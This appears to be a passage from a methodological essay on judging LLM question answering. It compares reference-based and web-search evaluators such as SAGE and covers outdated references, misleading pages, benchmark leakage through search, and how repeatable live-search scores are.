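FreshQA, the benchmark where conflicts over changing facts should be most common, had no human labels, and neither did NQ-Open or TriviaQA. For these three, the researchers used RefGPT as a substitute, which they call "silver human" and describe as a proxy rather than a gold standard. On FreshQA, SAGE agreed with RefGPT on 73% to 91% of answers, compared with 51% to 83% for the closed-book judges. This shows that search brings verdicts closer to the references. But if a candidate and the reference both say that this year's EMNLP conference is in Miami, SAGE lowers its agreement with RefGPT by correctly rejecting the answer in 2025.

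### When the judge and the reference conflict

Another problem with using a reference-based judge as the standard is that it may not follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA.

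Each question had one answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the swapped one. GPT-4o wrote both answers as full sentences. Each judge then marked both answers against both references, giving four verdicts per question. People checked the swaps and the verdicts the judges should have given.

One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and one swapped reference is Bing Russell, an actor. The last column shows how often GPT-4o gave the required verdict on NQ-Open when both references were of the same type, such as two people.

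| Reference | Answer | Required verdict | GPT-4o gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 94.5% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 98.5% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 26.8% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 91.7% |

GPT-4o usually rejected answers that were false in reality, even when they matched the reference exactly. Its overall accuracy fell from 96.5% with the original references to 59.3% with the swapped ones.

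The researchers tested 13 judges, and the table gives the accuracy of six before and after the swap. In a "same type" swap, for example, one person's name replaced another's. In a "different type" swap, the name of a place could replace a person's name.

| Judge | NQ-Open, same type | NQ-Open, different type | FreshQA, same type | FreshQA, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 → 64.2 | 87.0 → 29.0 | 96.5 → 70.3 | 85.4 → 36.5 |
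| Qwen3-30B | 98.5 → 69.7 | 94.6 → 40.6 | 98.1 → 69.7 | 94.8 → 47.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7 → 91.5 | 92.7 → 66.1 | 97.7 → 93.9 | 90.4 → 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 59.3 | 89.0 → 40.0 | 97.1 → 64.3 | 87.8 → 43.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 → 71.1 | 91.2 → 42.9 | 98.2 → 73.4 | 89.7 → 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 95.7 | 89.3 → 77.2 | 97.6 → 95.1 | 87.0 → 80.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable and that greater capability does not solve the problem. Larger models were not consistently more reliable than smaller ones of the same family. But some newer judges were much less vulnerable, at least when the swapped reference was a plausible kind of answer. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on same-type swaps, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version.

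#### Why judges ignore the reference

The judges most likely lose accuracy with swapped references because they rely on what they learned in training. One test used questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, with the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, which suggests that a judge can follow a changed reference when it matches its own answer.

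Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell more when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one, presumably because the judges had learned more about the famous person. On FreshQA, accuracy fell less for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change, probably because the judges had learned less firm answers for the fast-changing facts and so accepted the reference answer more readily.

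#### Attempts to fix it with prompts

The researchers tried four changes to the instructions or procedure, using GPT-4o. On NQ-Open with same-type swaps, the fall was 37 points with the standard prompt and 23 points when the prompt told the judge to use only the reference and ignore its own knowledge. A majority vote over five verdicts made almost no difference: the fall was 39 points.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made the fall slightly larger, at 40 points. With different-type swaps, the fall grew from 49 to 67 points with reasoning and to 84 with reasoning and voting. The exception was PopQA with same-type swaps, where reasoning nearly halved the fall.

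The researchers read 100 cases in which GPT-4o was right with the standard prompt but wrong after it reasoned. In all 100, it used outside knowledge in its written reasoning to override the reference answer. On a question about Mowgli's enemy, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

#### What this means when facts change

In this experiment, a judge has to accept "Bing Russell" if the reference says so. That is the right test of whether it follows instructions, but someone who wants to know whether an answer is true might prefer a judge that rejects it. When a fact has changed, the effect of ignoring the reference depends on what the judge remembers:

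- If the reference and the judge's memory are both outdated, the judge will probably accept the old answer and reject the current one.
- If only the reference is outdated, the judge may override it and accept the current answer. The verdict is then true, but it no longer measures agreement with the reference.
- If only the judge's memory is outdated, it may reject a current answer even though the reference supports it. Updating the references does not fully solve the problem in this case.

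The first and third cases could make RefGPT a poor standard for SAGE. When RefGPT and SAGE disagree, the reference may be outdated, RefGPT may have ignored a current reference, or SAGE may have made a mistake. A single agreement percentage doesn't distinguish between these three causes.

The reported falls probably overstate how often this happens with ordinary references, because real changes are seldom as strange as replacing Shere Khan with Bing Russell. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash against unaltered references, which found only one error. For the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of the question. Feng and colleagues also examined 26 correct answers that EVOUNA had marked incorrect. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers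 an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, so they mostly followed the references even when doing so gave the wrong verdict.

The flaw may have changed few of RefGPT's verdicts on FreshQA in the SAGE study. The references were newer than the models, so when a fact had recently changed, RefGPT would usually compare an old answer with a current reference. In the comparable FreshQA cases, which paired an original answer with a same-type swapped reference, GPT-4o gave the required verdict 94% of the time. The flaw is a greater risk when the candidate searches the web or is newer than its judge. Such a candidate will often give current answers, and GPT-4o accepted only 35% of the FreshQA answers that matched a same-type swapped reference.

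### A study that would decide the matter

To find out whether SAGE or RefGPT is more accurate, people need to check the answers on which they disagree. Let N be the total number of answers. Among the disagreements, let s be the number on which SAGE is right and r the number on which RefGPT is right. Then:

accuracy of SAGE − accuracy of RefGPT = (s − r) / N

SAGE and RefGPT each mark an answer as either correct or incorrect, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only these disagreements affect which method is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong on every other answer. On NQ-Open, they disagreed on about 87 of 300 answers on average. If SAGE were right on 60 of those and RefGPT on 27, SAGE would be 11 percentage points more accurate.

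A good study could work as follows:

1. Collect the candidate's answers, run both evaluators on the same day, and lock the verdicts so that nobody can change them.
2. Select every answer with opposite verdicts and a random sample of the rest.
3. Give human markers the question, the answer and a date, but no reference, model name or verdict. Ask whether the answer was correct on that date, and have them record their sources.
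4. Have two people mark each answer independently and a third settle disagreements. Allow them to mark a question as ambiguous or impossible to decide.
5. Reveal the references only after this, and record whether each one was outdated, incomplete, wrong or sound.

The date matters because the markers might work months after the search. Without it, they could mark an evaluator wrong for missing an event that happened after the search. The markers could also judge each answer as of the date when the reference was written. They could then identify outdated references directly, by finding answers that were right on that date but wrong on the day of the search.

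Estimating each method's overall accuracy requires the random sample in step 2, because both methods can make the same mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. It flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models chose the same supposedly wrong option. An automatic check of 998 of these found that 23.8% of the flags were justified. The paper does not apply that rate to the whole benchmark, because it selected the flagged questions for disagreement and they are likely to have more errors than the others.

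In some studies, the people who check disagreements can see the disputed verdicts. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two authors reviewed up to 100 cases in which a dataset's label and two language models did not all agree. They saw the label, the models' predictions and each other's decisions. Such a review can correct obvious mistakes, but a confident prediction could influence the reviewers.

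Blind marking has a drawback too, because people can miss evidence that an evaluator has found. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in research reports from their own fields. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of hidden test claims. After four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the current labels, they were right on 90.9%. Short factual questions are much easier to check, so blind marking should work better for them. But a study could still show the third marker the evidence from both sides after the first two have recorded their blind verdicts.

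Step 4 also has a precedent in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), which revised a benchmark of questions with many answers. It pooled the stored answers with those from several models, and people checked each one against evidence. They labelled some answers debatable and left them out of the scores. Leaving out debatable answers would suit AmbigQA, where a forced choice between correct and incorrect can depend mainly on how the marker reads the question.

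The work would not be expensive. For one candidate and one judge, SAGE and RefGPT give opposite verdicts on about 330 of the 1,500 answers across the five benchmarks. Marking each of these twice would take about 33 hours and cost $500 at the rates Badshah and colleagues assumed for their own markers. Looking up facts without a reference takes longer, so the real cost might be several times that, which is still small for a research project. If one method were right in 60% of these disagreements, 330 answers would be enough to distinguish that from chance. Only about 60 of them come from FreshQA, so a study of changing facts would need more questions or more candidates.

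### The closest study so far

No published study appears to have done all of this for an evaluator that searches the web in several rounds. The study by Feng and colleagues comes closest, testing FactForm, an evaluator that uses both references and search. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia queries from the question alone, and a second call turns the results into a short factual note. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked. If the answer does not match, the judge uses the note, and then its own memory if necessary.

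The researchers scored 998 EVOUNA answers and sealed the scores before anyone marked the answers. They then selected all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-based judges, and 233 at random from the remaining 831. Two people marked each of these 400 answers after looking up the facts, without seeing the references or the scores. Their kappa was 0.74, almost the same as in the Kamalloo study, which suggests that agreement above 0.95 is unusual when markers can't see a reference.

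The table compares FactForm with the best reference-based judge, which marked answers only as correct or incorrect. The first two rows show average errors in the score, from 0 to 1. The last two rows average the errors on right and wrong answers within each group.

| | FactForm | Reference-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored too low | 0.082 | 0.198 |
| Wrong answers scored too high | 0.073 | 0.027 |
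| Error on answers EVOUNA marks incorrect | 0.156 | 0.316 to 0.346* |
| Error on answers EVOUNA marks correct | 0.244 | 0.192 |

*Range for all three reference-based judges.

FactForm accepted many right answers that the references had missed, but it also accepted more wrong ones. Its overall error was lower, at 0.077 compared with 0.112. Without the factual note, its error rose to 0.087, still lower than any reference-based judge's, so search explains only part of the improvement. The structured form that the judge fills in seems to matter as well.

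The human verdicts also help to explain SAGE's high score on NQ-Open. RefGPT accepted 55% of those answers and rejected 45%. If 30% of its rejections and 4% of its acceptances were wrong, as in EVOUNA, the true share of correct answers would be about 67%, close to SAGE's average of 68%. The candidates and questions differ, and EVOUNA also includes TriviaQA, so the match could be partly luck. Still, it makes incomplete references a more likely explanation than leniency by SAGE for most of the 13-point gap between SAGE and RefGPT. Even if SAGE's total is nearly correct, it could be wrong about many individual answers.

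The study is a weak test of how the scores handle facts that change. Wang and colleagues removed most questions with changing answers when they built EVOUNA, and FactForm normally accepts an answer that matches the reference. It could accept an outdated answer, such as Félix Hernández's 2012 perfect game, if that was the stored reference. SAGE is supposed to catch this kind of error.

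## When does the searching evaluator get it wrong?

A search-based evaluator can catch an outdated answer only if it finds the right page and reads it correctly. Both steps can fail. Badshah and colleagues found five types of error in their 100 disagreements between SAGE and the human majority:

| Type of error | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32% | The evidence is accurate, but the judge misreads it or draws the wrong conclusion |
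| Misread question | 23% | The queries look for the wrong thing |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | The search finds too little |
| Hallucination | 13% | The evidence is unclear, and the judge falls back on memory and invents a reason |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% | The sources disagree, and the judge does not resolve the conflict |

The paper does not explain the other 10%. With only 100 cases, the difference between 32% and 23% could easily be due to chance. Still, in 52 of the 90 sorted cases, the main problem was how the judge used the evidence rather than how it searched.

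### What the published cases show

One AmbigQA question is "When does the new Royal Liverpool Hospital open before redevelopment?" The candidate answered 2022. SAGE handled it as follows:

1. **First query:** the hospital's original opening date before redevelopment.
2. **Summary:** the hospital opened in 1978.
3. **Reflection:** the candidate's answer is 2022, but the original opening was in 1978.
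4. **Refined query:** "Royal Liverpool Hospital redevelopment opening date 2022".
5. **Summary:** the hospital reopened in 2022, and the move began on September 28 of that year.
6. **Verdict:** correct, although the right answer was 1978.

SAGE interpreted the question correctly in its first query and found the right date, although Badshah and colleagues class the error as a misread question. The error began when SAGE put the candidate's answer into the second query, found a real event in 2022, and treated it as support. The question is also confusing, because "new" suggests the 2022 building and "before redevelopment" suggests the 1978 one.

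In the Marconi case, SAGE's first reflection included the point that the question was about the first wireless communication, not the first practical system. SAGE therefore searched for experiments before Marconi, found Bose's demonstration and a report of wireless telegraphy on ships in 1891, and rejected Marconi. Badshah and colleagues call the rejection a reasoning error because SAGE missed the difference between a first communication and a first practical system, but its first reflection had already noted that difference. A better objection is that the summary describes Bose's experiment only as a transmission of electromagnetic waves, and SAGE never checked whether that counts as telegraphy.

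In the paper's text, SAGE accepts Marconi in this case, but the printed verdict is a rejection. The same contradiction appears in the *Roseanne* case, where the rejection seems to have been correct, and in a case about two bands, Lush and P.O.D. Some printed reflections mention SAGE's final mistake before SAGE has given a verdict, so they can't be exact records of what the model wrote. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide. If one of five chosen examples is not an evaluator error, the other cases probably include more like it.

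The question in the band case is whether Lush and P.O.D. both have four members. The candidate answered yes, and SAGE rejected this after finding sources that gave Lush two, four or five members. Lush changed its line-up over the years, so sources can disagree and still each be right about the period they describe. The question gives no date, and SAGE did not work out which period each source described.

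### Old and new facts online together

This problem is common with facts that change, because old pages usually stay online after new ones appear. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models handle it. The models in that study answered questions instead of marking answers, but SAGE has much the same task when it must work out which of several conflicting pages is still right.

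Their set of tools and benchmarks, TREK, includes a method for finding out why a model gave a wrong answer. The method starts from pages known to contain the right answer and applies two tests. The retrieval test checks the search:

1. If the model's search returned the right pages, the search succeeded.
2. If it did not, a second model looks for the same information in the other pages that the search returned. If the information is there, the search still succeeded.
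3. If the information is missing, the second model checks the queries. Poor queries count as a query failure, and good queries without useful results count as a retrieval failure.

The post-retrieval test checks how the model uses the pages:

1. The model answers again with only the right pages. If it is wrong, it has failed to interpret them.
2. If it is right, it answers once more with the right pages plus everything its own search had returned. If it is now wrong, the other pages have distracted it.

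The researchers run both tests on every failure, so one wrong answer can involve both a poor search and poor reading. Two human reviewers checked the results for 94 cases, and their diagnoses agreed with the automatic ones at a kappa of 0.93. Rerunning the model gives better evidence than sorting cases by eye, because it shows whether the extra pages changed the answer. In the hospital case, the post-retrieval test might well have found distraction, since SAGE had the 1978 date but later failed to use it.

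#### Results on real questions

Hu and colleagues took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three benchmarks. Of these, 49 came from FreshQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, which tests multi-step searching. The other 64 came from SealQA, whose creators revised each question until leading models failed it. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Without search | With search |
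|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |

Search helped every model, but even GPT-5.4 got three in ten questions wrong. The average depends heavily on the mix of questions, since GPT-5.4 scored 85.7% on FreshQA questions and 54.7% on SealQA questions.

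GPT-5.4 also needed OpenAI's own search tool to do this well. It scored 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than its 48.6% without search. On hard questions about recent facts, a strong model can do worse with an outside search service than from memory, which is a risk for evaluators like SAGE that rely on such services. But Qwen3.8-27B improved with every service, and Tavily clearly improved SAGE's verdicts on AmbigQA.

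Most failures involved a mistake in using the pages the search had found. This was true of 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures analysed and 100% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while 27.8% and 23.1% involved a mistake in searching. The published significance tests fit samples of only 18 and 26 failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If so, 42 of the 44 failures still involved a mistake in using the pages. The usual cause was distraction, meaning that the model could answer from the right pages alone but went wrong when it also saw conflicting ones.

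This suggests that better search would fix only some of an evaluator's errors. SAGE's error analysis also found more problems in how the judge used evidence than in how it searched, though by a smaller margin. Its judges were much weaker models, and most of its questions were about facts that do not change.

#### When the reference was wrong

The researchers also checked whether the reference answers were still right. Of the errors they found, 86% came from changing knowledge. In 76% of the errors, the answer itself had changed, and in 10% the cited pages no longer supported it.

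Some of the benchmark's references went out of date, even though it was built to study changing facts, and the number of wrong references may have been large. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gave 94 answers that were marked wrong, but the significance tests seem to cover only 44 of them. If the references or the marking were wrong for the other 50, GPT-5.4 was right on 87.5% of the questions, not 70.1%. But the paper describes all 94 as failures of the system, so 87.5% is a possible upper limit, not an estimate.

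### Which pages mislead a model

Search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues built a second benchmark from the same 144 questions with a fixed set of pages for each. The model receives the right pages and up to 20 misleading ones, of four kinds:

- Outdated pages give an answer that used to be right.
- Off-scope pages answer a slightly different question, such as which *artist* has won the most Album of the Year awards when the question is not limited to artists.
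- Republished pages are outdated pages with a new date.
- Fabricated pages are copies of right pages in which a language model has replaced the answer with a false one.

The researchers tested four mixes of pages. The last two contain the same pages, but only one shows their web addresses. Republished and fabricated pages had suspicious invented addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

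| Pages provided | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated and off-scope pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| With all four kinds, addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| With all four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by 6 to 8 points. A model can often avoid them by choosing the page with the latest date. Off-scope pages make this harder, because the researchers preferred ones that were newer than the right page. A model that picks the newest page will then answer the wrong question.

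The largest losses came from the mixes with republished and fabricated pages. Those two kinds always appeared together, so the results do not show which did more damage. They also made up about half of the misleading pages, presumably far more than an ordinary search would return. The outdated and off-scope pages were real, so their results are a better guide to everyday searching.

Even when given only the right pages, the models were marked wrong on about three in ten questions. This was partly because the researchers kept the original reference answers, including those they had found to be wrong.

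#### Dates and sources

Hu and colleagues swapped the labels on the pages without changing the text to see what the models relied on. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and forged pages. They conclude that models judge pages more by surface signals than by content.

Relying on a page's date and web address is partly sensible. If two pages name different record holders, a reader who has never heard of either person may have no way except the dates to tell which is current. But dates and addresses can mislead, for example when a website updates the date on an old article.

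SAGE's judge probably has less of this information than the TREK models did, because SAGE first condenses the search snippets into a short summary, and the summary prompt has no instruction to keep dates or web addresses. If the judge receives only "one source says X and another says Y", its evidence is closer to the mix with hidden addresses. None of SAGE's prompts includes the current date either, so the judge has to guess what "this year" means. Both problems would be easy to fix.

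#### Does reading more pages make it worse?

Badshah and colleagues said agreement dropped after a fourth round of searching because there were too many sources. The TREK results offer little support for this. GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.5% with 5 outdated pages, 57.8% with 10, 60.9% with 15 and 57.8% with 20, which shows no clear trend. Moving the right page to the beginning, middle or end made no clear difference either. These tests used only 64 questions, so they could have missed a small effect, and GPT-5.4 mini is much better at reading long texts than the judges in the SAGE study. Still, the results suggest that the kind of page matters more than the number of pages.

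Forged pages did less harm when the model first chose which pages were relevant, current and reliable, and then answered from those alone. With all four kinds of misleading page present and web addresses shown, this filtering raised the scores of GPT-5.4 mini from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B from 43.1% to 59.0%. It did little or nothing for the milder mixes, and lowered some scores slightly. The paper gives conflicting results for GLM-4.7-Flash. SAGE's reflection step has a similar purpose, but it checks a summary, which may already combine material from good and bad pages.

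### Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

An evaluator starts with a proposed answer, which can make its task easier, so the TREK percentages don't measure how often an evaluator would be wrong. To reject "Félix Hernández, 2012" as the last perfect game, SAGE only had to find one later perfect game, whether or not it was the most recent. An evaluator can therefore give the right verdict even when it is wrong about the true answer.

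Confirming that an answer is still current can be harder. If the candidate answers "Domingo Germán, 2023", the evaluator has to establish that nobody has thrown a perfect game since. A page from 2023 can't show this, and a search that finds no later perfect game may have missed one.

A proposed answer can also steer the evaluator toward evidence that supports it, as happened in the hospital case. An outdated answer is especially risky, because old pages that present it as current are easy to find. Someone who starts with only the question might see the newer answer first.

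Researchers could measure the difference by having one model do both tasks with the same pages. The model would answer each question, then mark three answers to it: a correct one, an outdated one and an unrelated wrong one. The TREK pages would suit this test once someone had corrected the outdated references.

### When the candidate and the evaluator read the same wrong page

The evaluator mistakes described so far are independent of the candidate's, but the two may make the same mistake if both search the web. For example, if the candidate copies an outdated figure from a prominent page and the evaluator's search returns the same page, the evaluator will probably accept the answer.

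The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a candidate answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator looks up its own answer to each question and also gets 70 right. The evaluator accepts the candidate's answer whenever the two answers match.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 49 | 70 |
| Right answers rejected | 21 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 30 |
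| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 0 |
| Candidate's score | 49% | 100% |
| Verdicts that are right | 79% | 70% |

In the first column, the candidate and the evaluator make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. In the second, the same pages mislead both on the same 30 questions. The candidate is equally accurate in both columns, but it scores 49% in the first and 100% in the second. Real cases will fall in between. A model that uses the same search service as the evaluator could therefore score higher than an equally accurate model that uses a different one.

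SAGE has little protection against this. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to discount a false or outdated claim that several sources share. More rounds of searching may not help, because websites copy from each other and can repeat the same mistake. The SAGE study could not measure the problem because its candidates answered without searching, so they never read SAGE's search results. They could still have learned a false claim in training from a page that SAGE later found.

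TREK provides some indirect evidence. It tested three models from different companies on the same pages. Outdated pages lowered their accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and the mix with hidden addresses lowered it by 35 to 37 points. Different models therefore seem about equally easy to mislead, but each could have failed on different questions. The important figure is how often two models that read the same pages give the same wrong answer.

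An experiment could measure whether the evaluator accepts more wrong answers when it finds the same pages as the candidate. Researchers would collect answers from a candidate that searches, have people mark them without seeing the references, and run the evaluator twice, once with the candidate's search service and once with another. If the evaluator accepts more of the wrong answers when it uses the candidate's service, shared pages are part of the reason. The researchers would need to repeat the test on answers from a candidate that did not search, because one service may be worse than the other.

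### When the search finds the benchmark's own answers

Many websites carry copies of public benchmarks' questions and answers. If a search-based evaluator finds one of these copies, it may just compare the candidate's answer with the reference answer given there. It is then acting as a reference-based judge, although its verdict looks like the result of independent research.

Most studies of this problem concern models that answer questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether three Perplexity search agents retrieved copies of the benchmark from Hugging Face. They did so for about 1% of SimpleQA questions, 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions) and 2% to 4% of questions from GPQA (a graduate-level science test). In one case, an agent found the stored answer and chose it over its own calculation.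 When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

These rates count only copies on Hugging Face. Blocking the site had little effect on overall scores, and Han and colleagues suspect that papers, blogs and other copies also leak answers. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the risk varies with the search tool.

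Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on any website. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to detect pages that revealed the answer. The table shows how often the agent found such a page, and how often its current answer was correct just before and just after finding it. It leaves out two small benchmarks where this happened ten or fewer times.

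| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 8% | 48% |

The figures exaggerate the effect because the agent often had no answer yet at the earlier point, which counted as wrong. Still, a leaked answer usually determined the agent's answer. Pages that contained the question but not the answer did not reliably help.

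Among commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, compared with 9 for Step Deep Research and none for Valyu. But Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so these leaked answers can have added very little. Valyu seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, and it found leaked answers for 78% of the questions on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

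A system that finds a leaked answer can sometimes answer correctly without it. After finding 11 cases involving leaked answers in one of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reran the questions without the leaked pages, and the system still answered 8 correctly.

#### How often could this affect SAGE?

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) has the setup most like SAGE's. It used the first part of each question as a Tavily query and examined the top five snippets. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. A search can find the answer on an ordinary page, so this figure doesn't measure leakage. For 13.8% of the questions, the snippets contained both the answer and a good part of the question's wording, which is a better estimate of how often a search finds copied test material.

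SAGE's published procedure has no step that removes copies of a benchmark. TriviaQA seems especially exposed, because its questions came from quiz sources and a search can return the page the reference answer came from. That page may be good evidence if the quiz was right, but if the quiz was wrong, the page contains the same mistake and cannot be used to correct the reference.

Leaks would also make SAGE look better than it is, because verdicts based on copied references would agree more often with RefGPT and with human markers who saw the references. But SAGE would lose its main advantage on facts that change. If it found a copy of SelfAware, for instance, it might reject "India" as the most populated country because the copy gives "China".

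The SAGE results suggest that SAGE did not often find the stored references. If it had, it should have agreed with RefGPT much more than it did on HotpotQA and NQ-Open. But the results cannot rule out a leak rate of a few per cent, which would matter for the small number of questions with outdated references.

Some remedies for question-answering agents do not suit evaluators. Han and colleagues tried limiting the search to pages published before the benchmark, which should exclude most copies of it. An evaluator cannot do this, because it would also lose every page about what has changed since. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, that date filters are too unreliable for credible tests set in the past. They recommend stronger safeguards or fixed, dated copies of web pages.

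It would be more practical to block known benchmark sites and discard any page that contains most of the question word for word. Researchers could then mark the same answers again and count how many verdicts change. They should check those changes before treating them as corrections, because the filter would also remove some legitimate pages that repeat a common question.

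## Can a score that depends on live search be repeated and its error bounded?

EM and token F1 give the same score every time the same program compares the same answers with the same references. They also repeat any mistake in the references. As long as SelfAware's stored answer for the most populated country is China, both will mark "India" wrong.

A search-based score can change from one week to the next even if the answers stay the same, mainly because the facts have changed or the search has returned different pages. A change in the facts justifies a new score, at least if the score is meant to measure whether the answers are true today, but a change in the search results only adds noise. The evaluator's own randomness can add a little more.

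### Did the facts change, or only the search results?

Badshah and colleagues ran the full SAGE evaluator on two separate days, with GPT-4o-mini as both candidate and judge. Macro-F1 against the human verdicts was 0.96 on AmbigQA and 0.85 on HotpotQA both times. This match is reassuring but a coarse test of repeatability, because with 300 answers one changed verdict moves macro-F1 by only about 0.003, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The study does not give the number of changed verdicts or the time between runs.

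In a later study, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) searched for 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 2,000 HotpotQA questions, then repeated the searches after a longer gap of about three months. They compared the top three results using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of three that share two pages have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5.

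The average overlap was 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on HotpotQA, falling to 0.30 and 0.24 when a page also had to keep its rank. But the evaluator's error rate barely changed, presumably because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones. At one setting, it went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA.

This turnover seems normal. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated ordinary searches about two months apart and found a 45% overlap in links. The AI search tools it compared had even less overlap, although the topics they covered stayed much the same.

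The SAGE test and the three-month test provide little evidence about fast-changing facts. Earlier estimates suggest that 2% to 6% of TriviaQA questions and about 10% of HotpotQA questions are time-sensitive, and few of those answers would change within three months. For a stable fact such as Henry VIII's birthplace, a new page will usually give the same answer as the old one.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the information itself changes. It has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips. The judge checks whether the web pages an AI agent cited support its claims. It opens those pages directly, so search rankings can't affect the check.

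When the researchers judged the same agents' work again, without changing it, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30 days. Judging another fixed set of results five times gave scores between 85.5% and 86.3%, so randomness in the judge is too small to explain the fall. Some of the fall could come from pages that no longer opened, and some from changes in prices and availability, which happen quickly. A benchmark of factual questions would probably lose fewer points in a month.

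This fall is correct if the score is meant to measure whether the work is still valid on the day of marking, but a mistake if it is meant to measure whether the agent was right when it answered, because the agent then loses points for things that happened afterwards. When three agents did the tasks in fresh runs a month apart, and the judge marked each run promptly, their scores did not fall systematically and their ranking stayed the same. Researchers who compare models should therefore collect and mark all the answers at about the same time.

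*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gives similar advice, because a search company can change its ranking system without notice. It also recommends storing the raw search results. *VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address and text of each result. It also puts a date in any question whose answer may change. With records like these, researchers could separate the causes of a changed score:

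1. Mark the answers again using the stored search results. Any changed verdicts come from randomness in the evaluator.
2. Search again on the same day and mark the answers again. Any further changes come mostly from the search.
3. Search again a month later, and have a person check each changed verdict. This shows whether the answer's truth changed or only the evidence did.

No published study appears to have done the third step for fast-changing questions. Stored results make a search-based score almost as repeatable as EM, but they go out of date, as reference answers do.

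### Giving a verdict only when the evaluator is confident

Even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, from August 2026, tries to limit how often an evaluator's verdicts are wrong by letting it decline to give one. It handles each answer as follows:

1. The evaluator acts as a closed-book judge and returns "True" or "False".
2. The program measures the evaluator's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to those two words.
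3. If the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, t₁, the evaluator keeps the verdict and does not search.
4. Otherwise, it searches the web once with the original question, reads the top three results and gives a second verdict.
5. If the uncertainty of the second verdict is at or below another threshold, t₂, the evaluator keeps that verdict.
6. If not, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person to mark.

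If p is the probability of "True", the uncertainty is:

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

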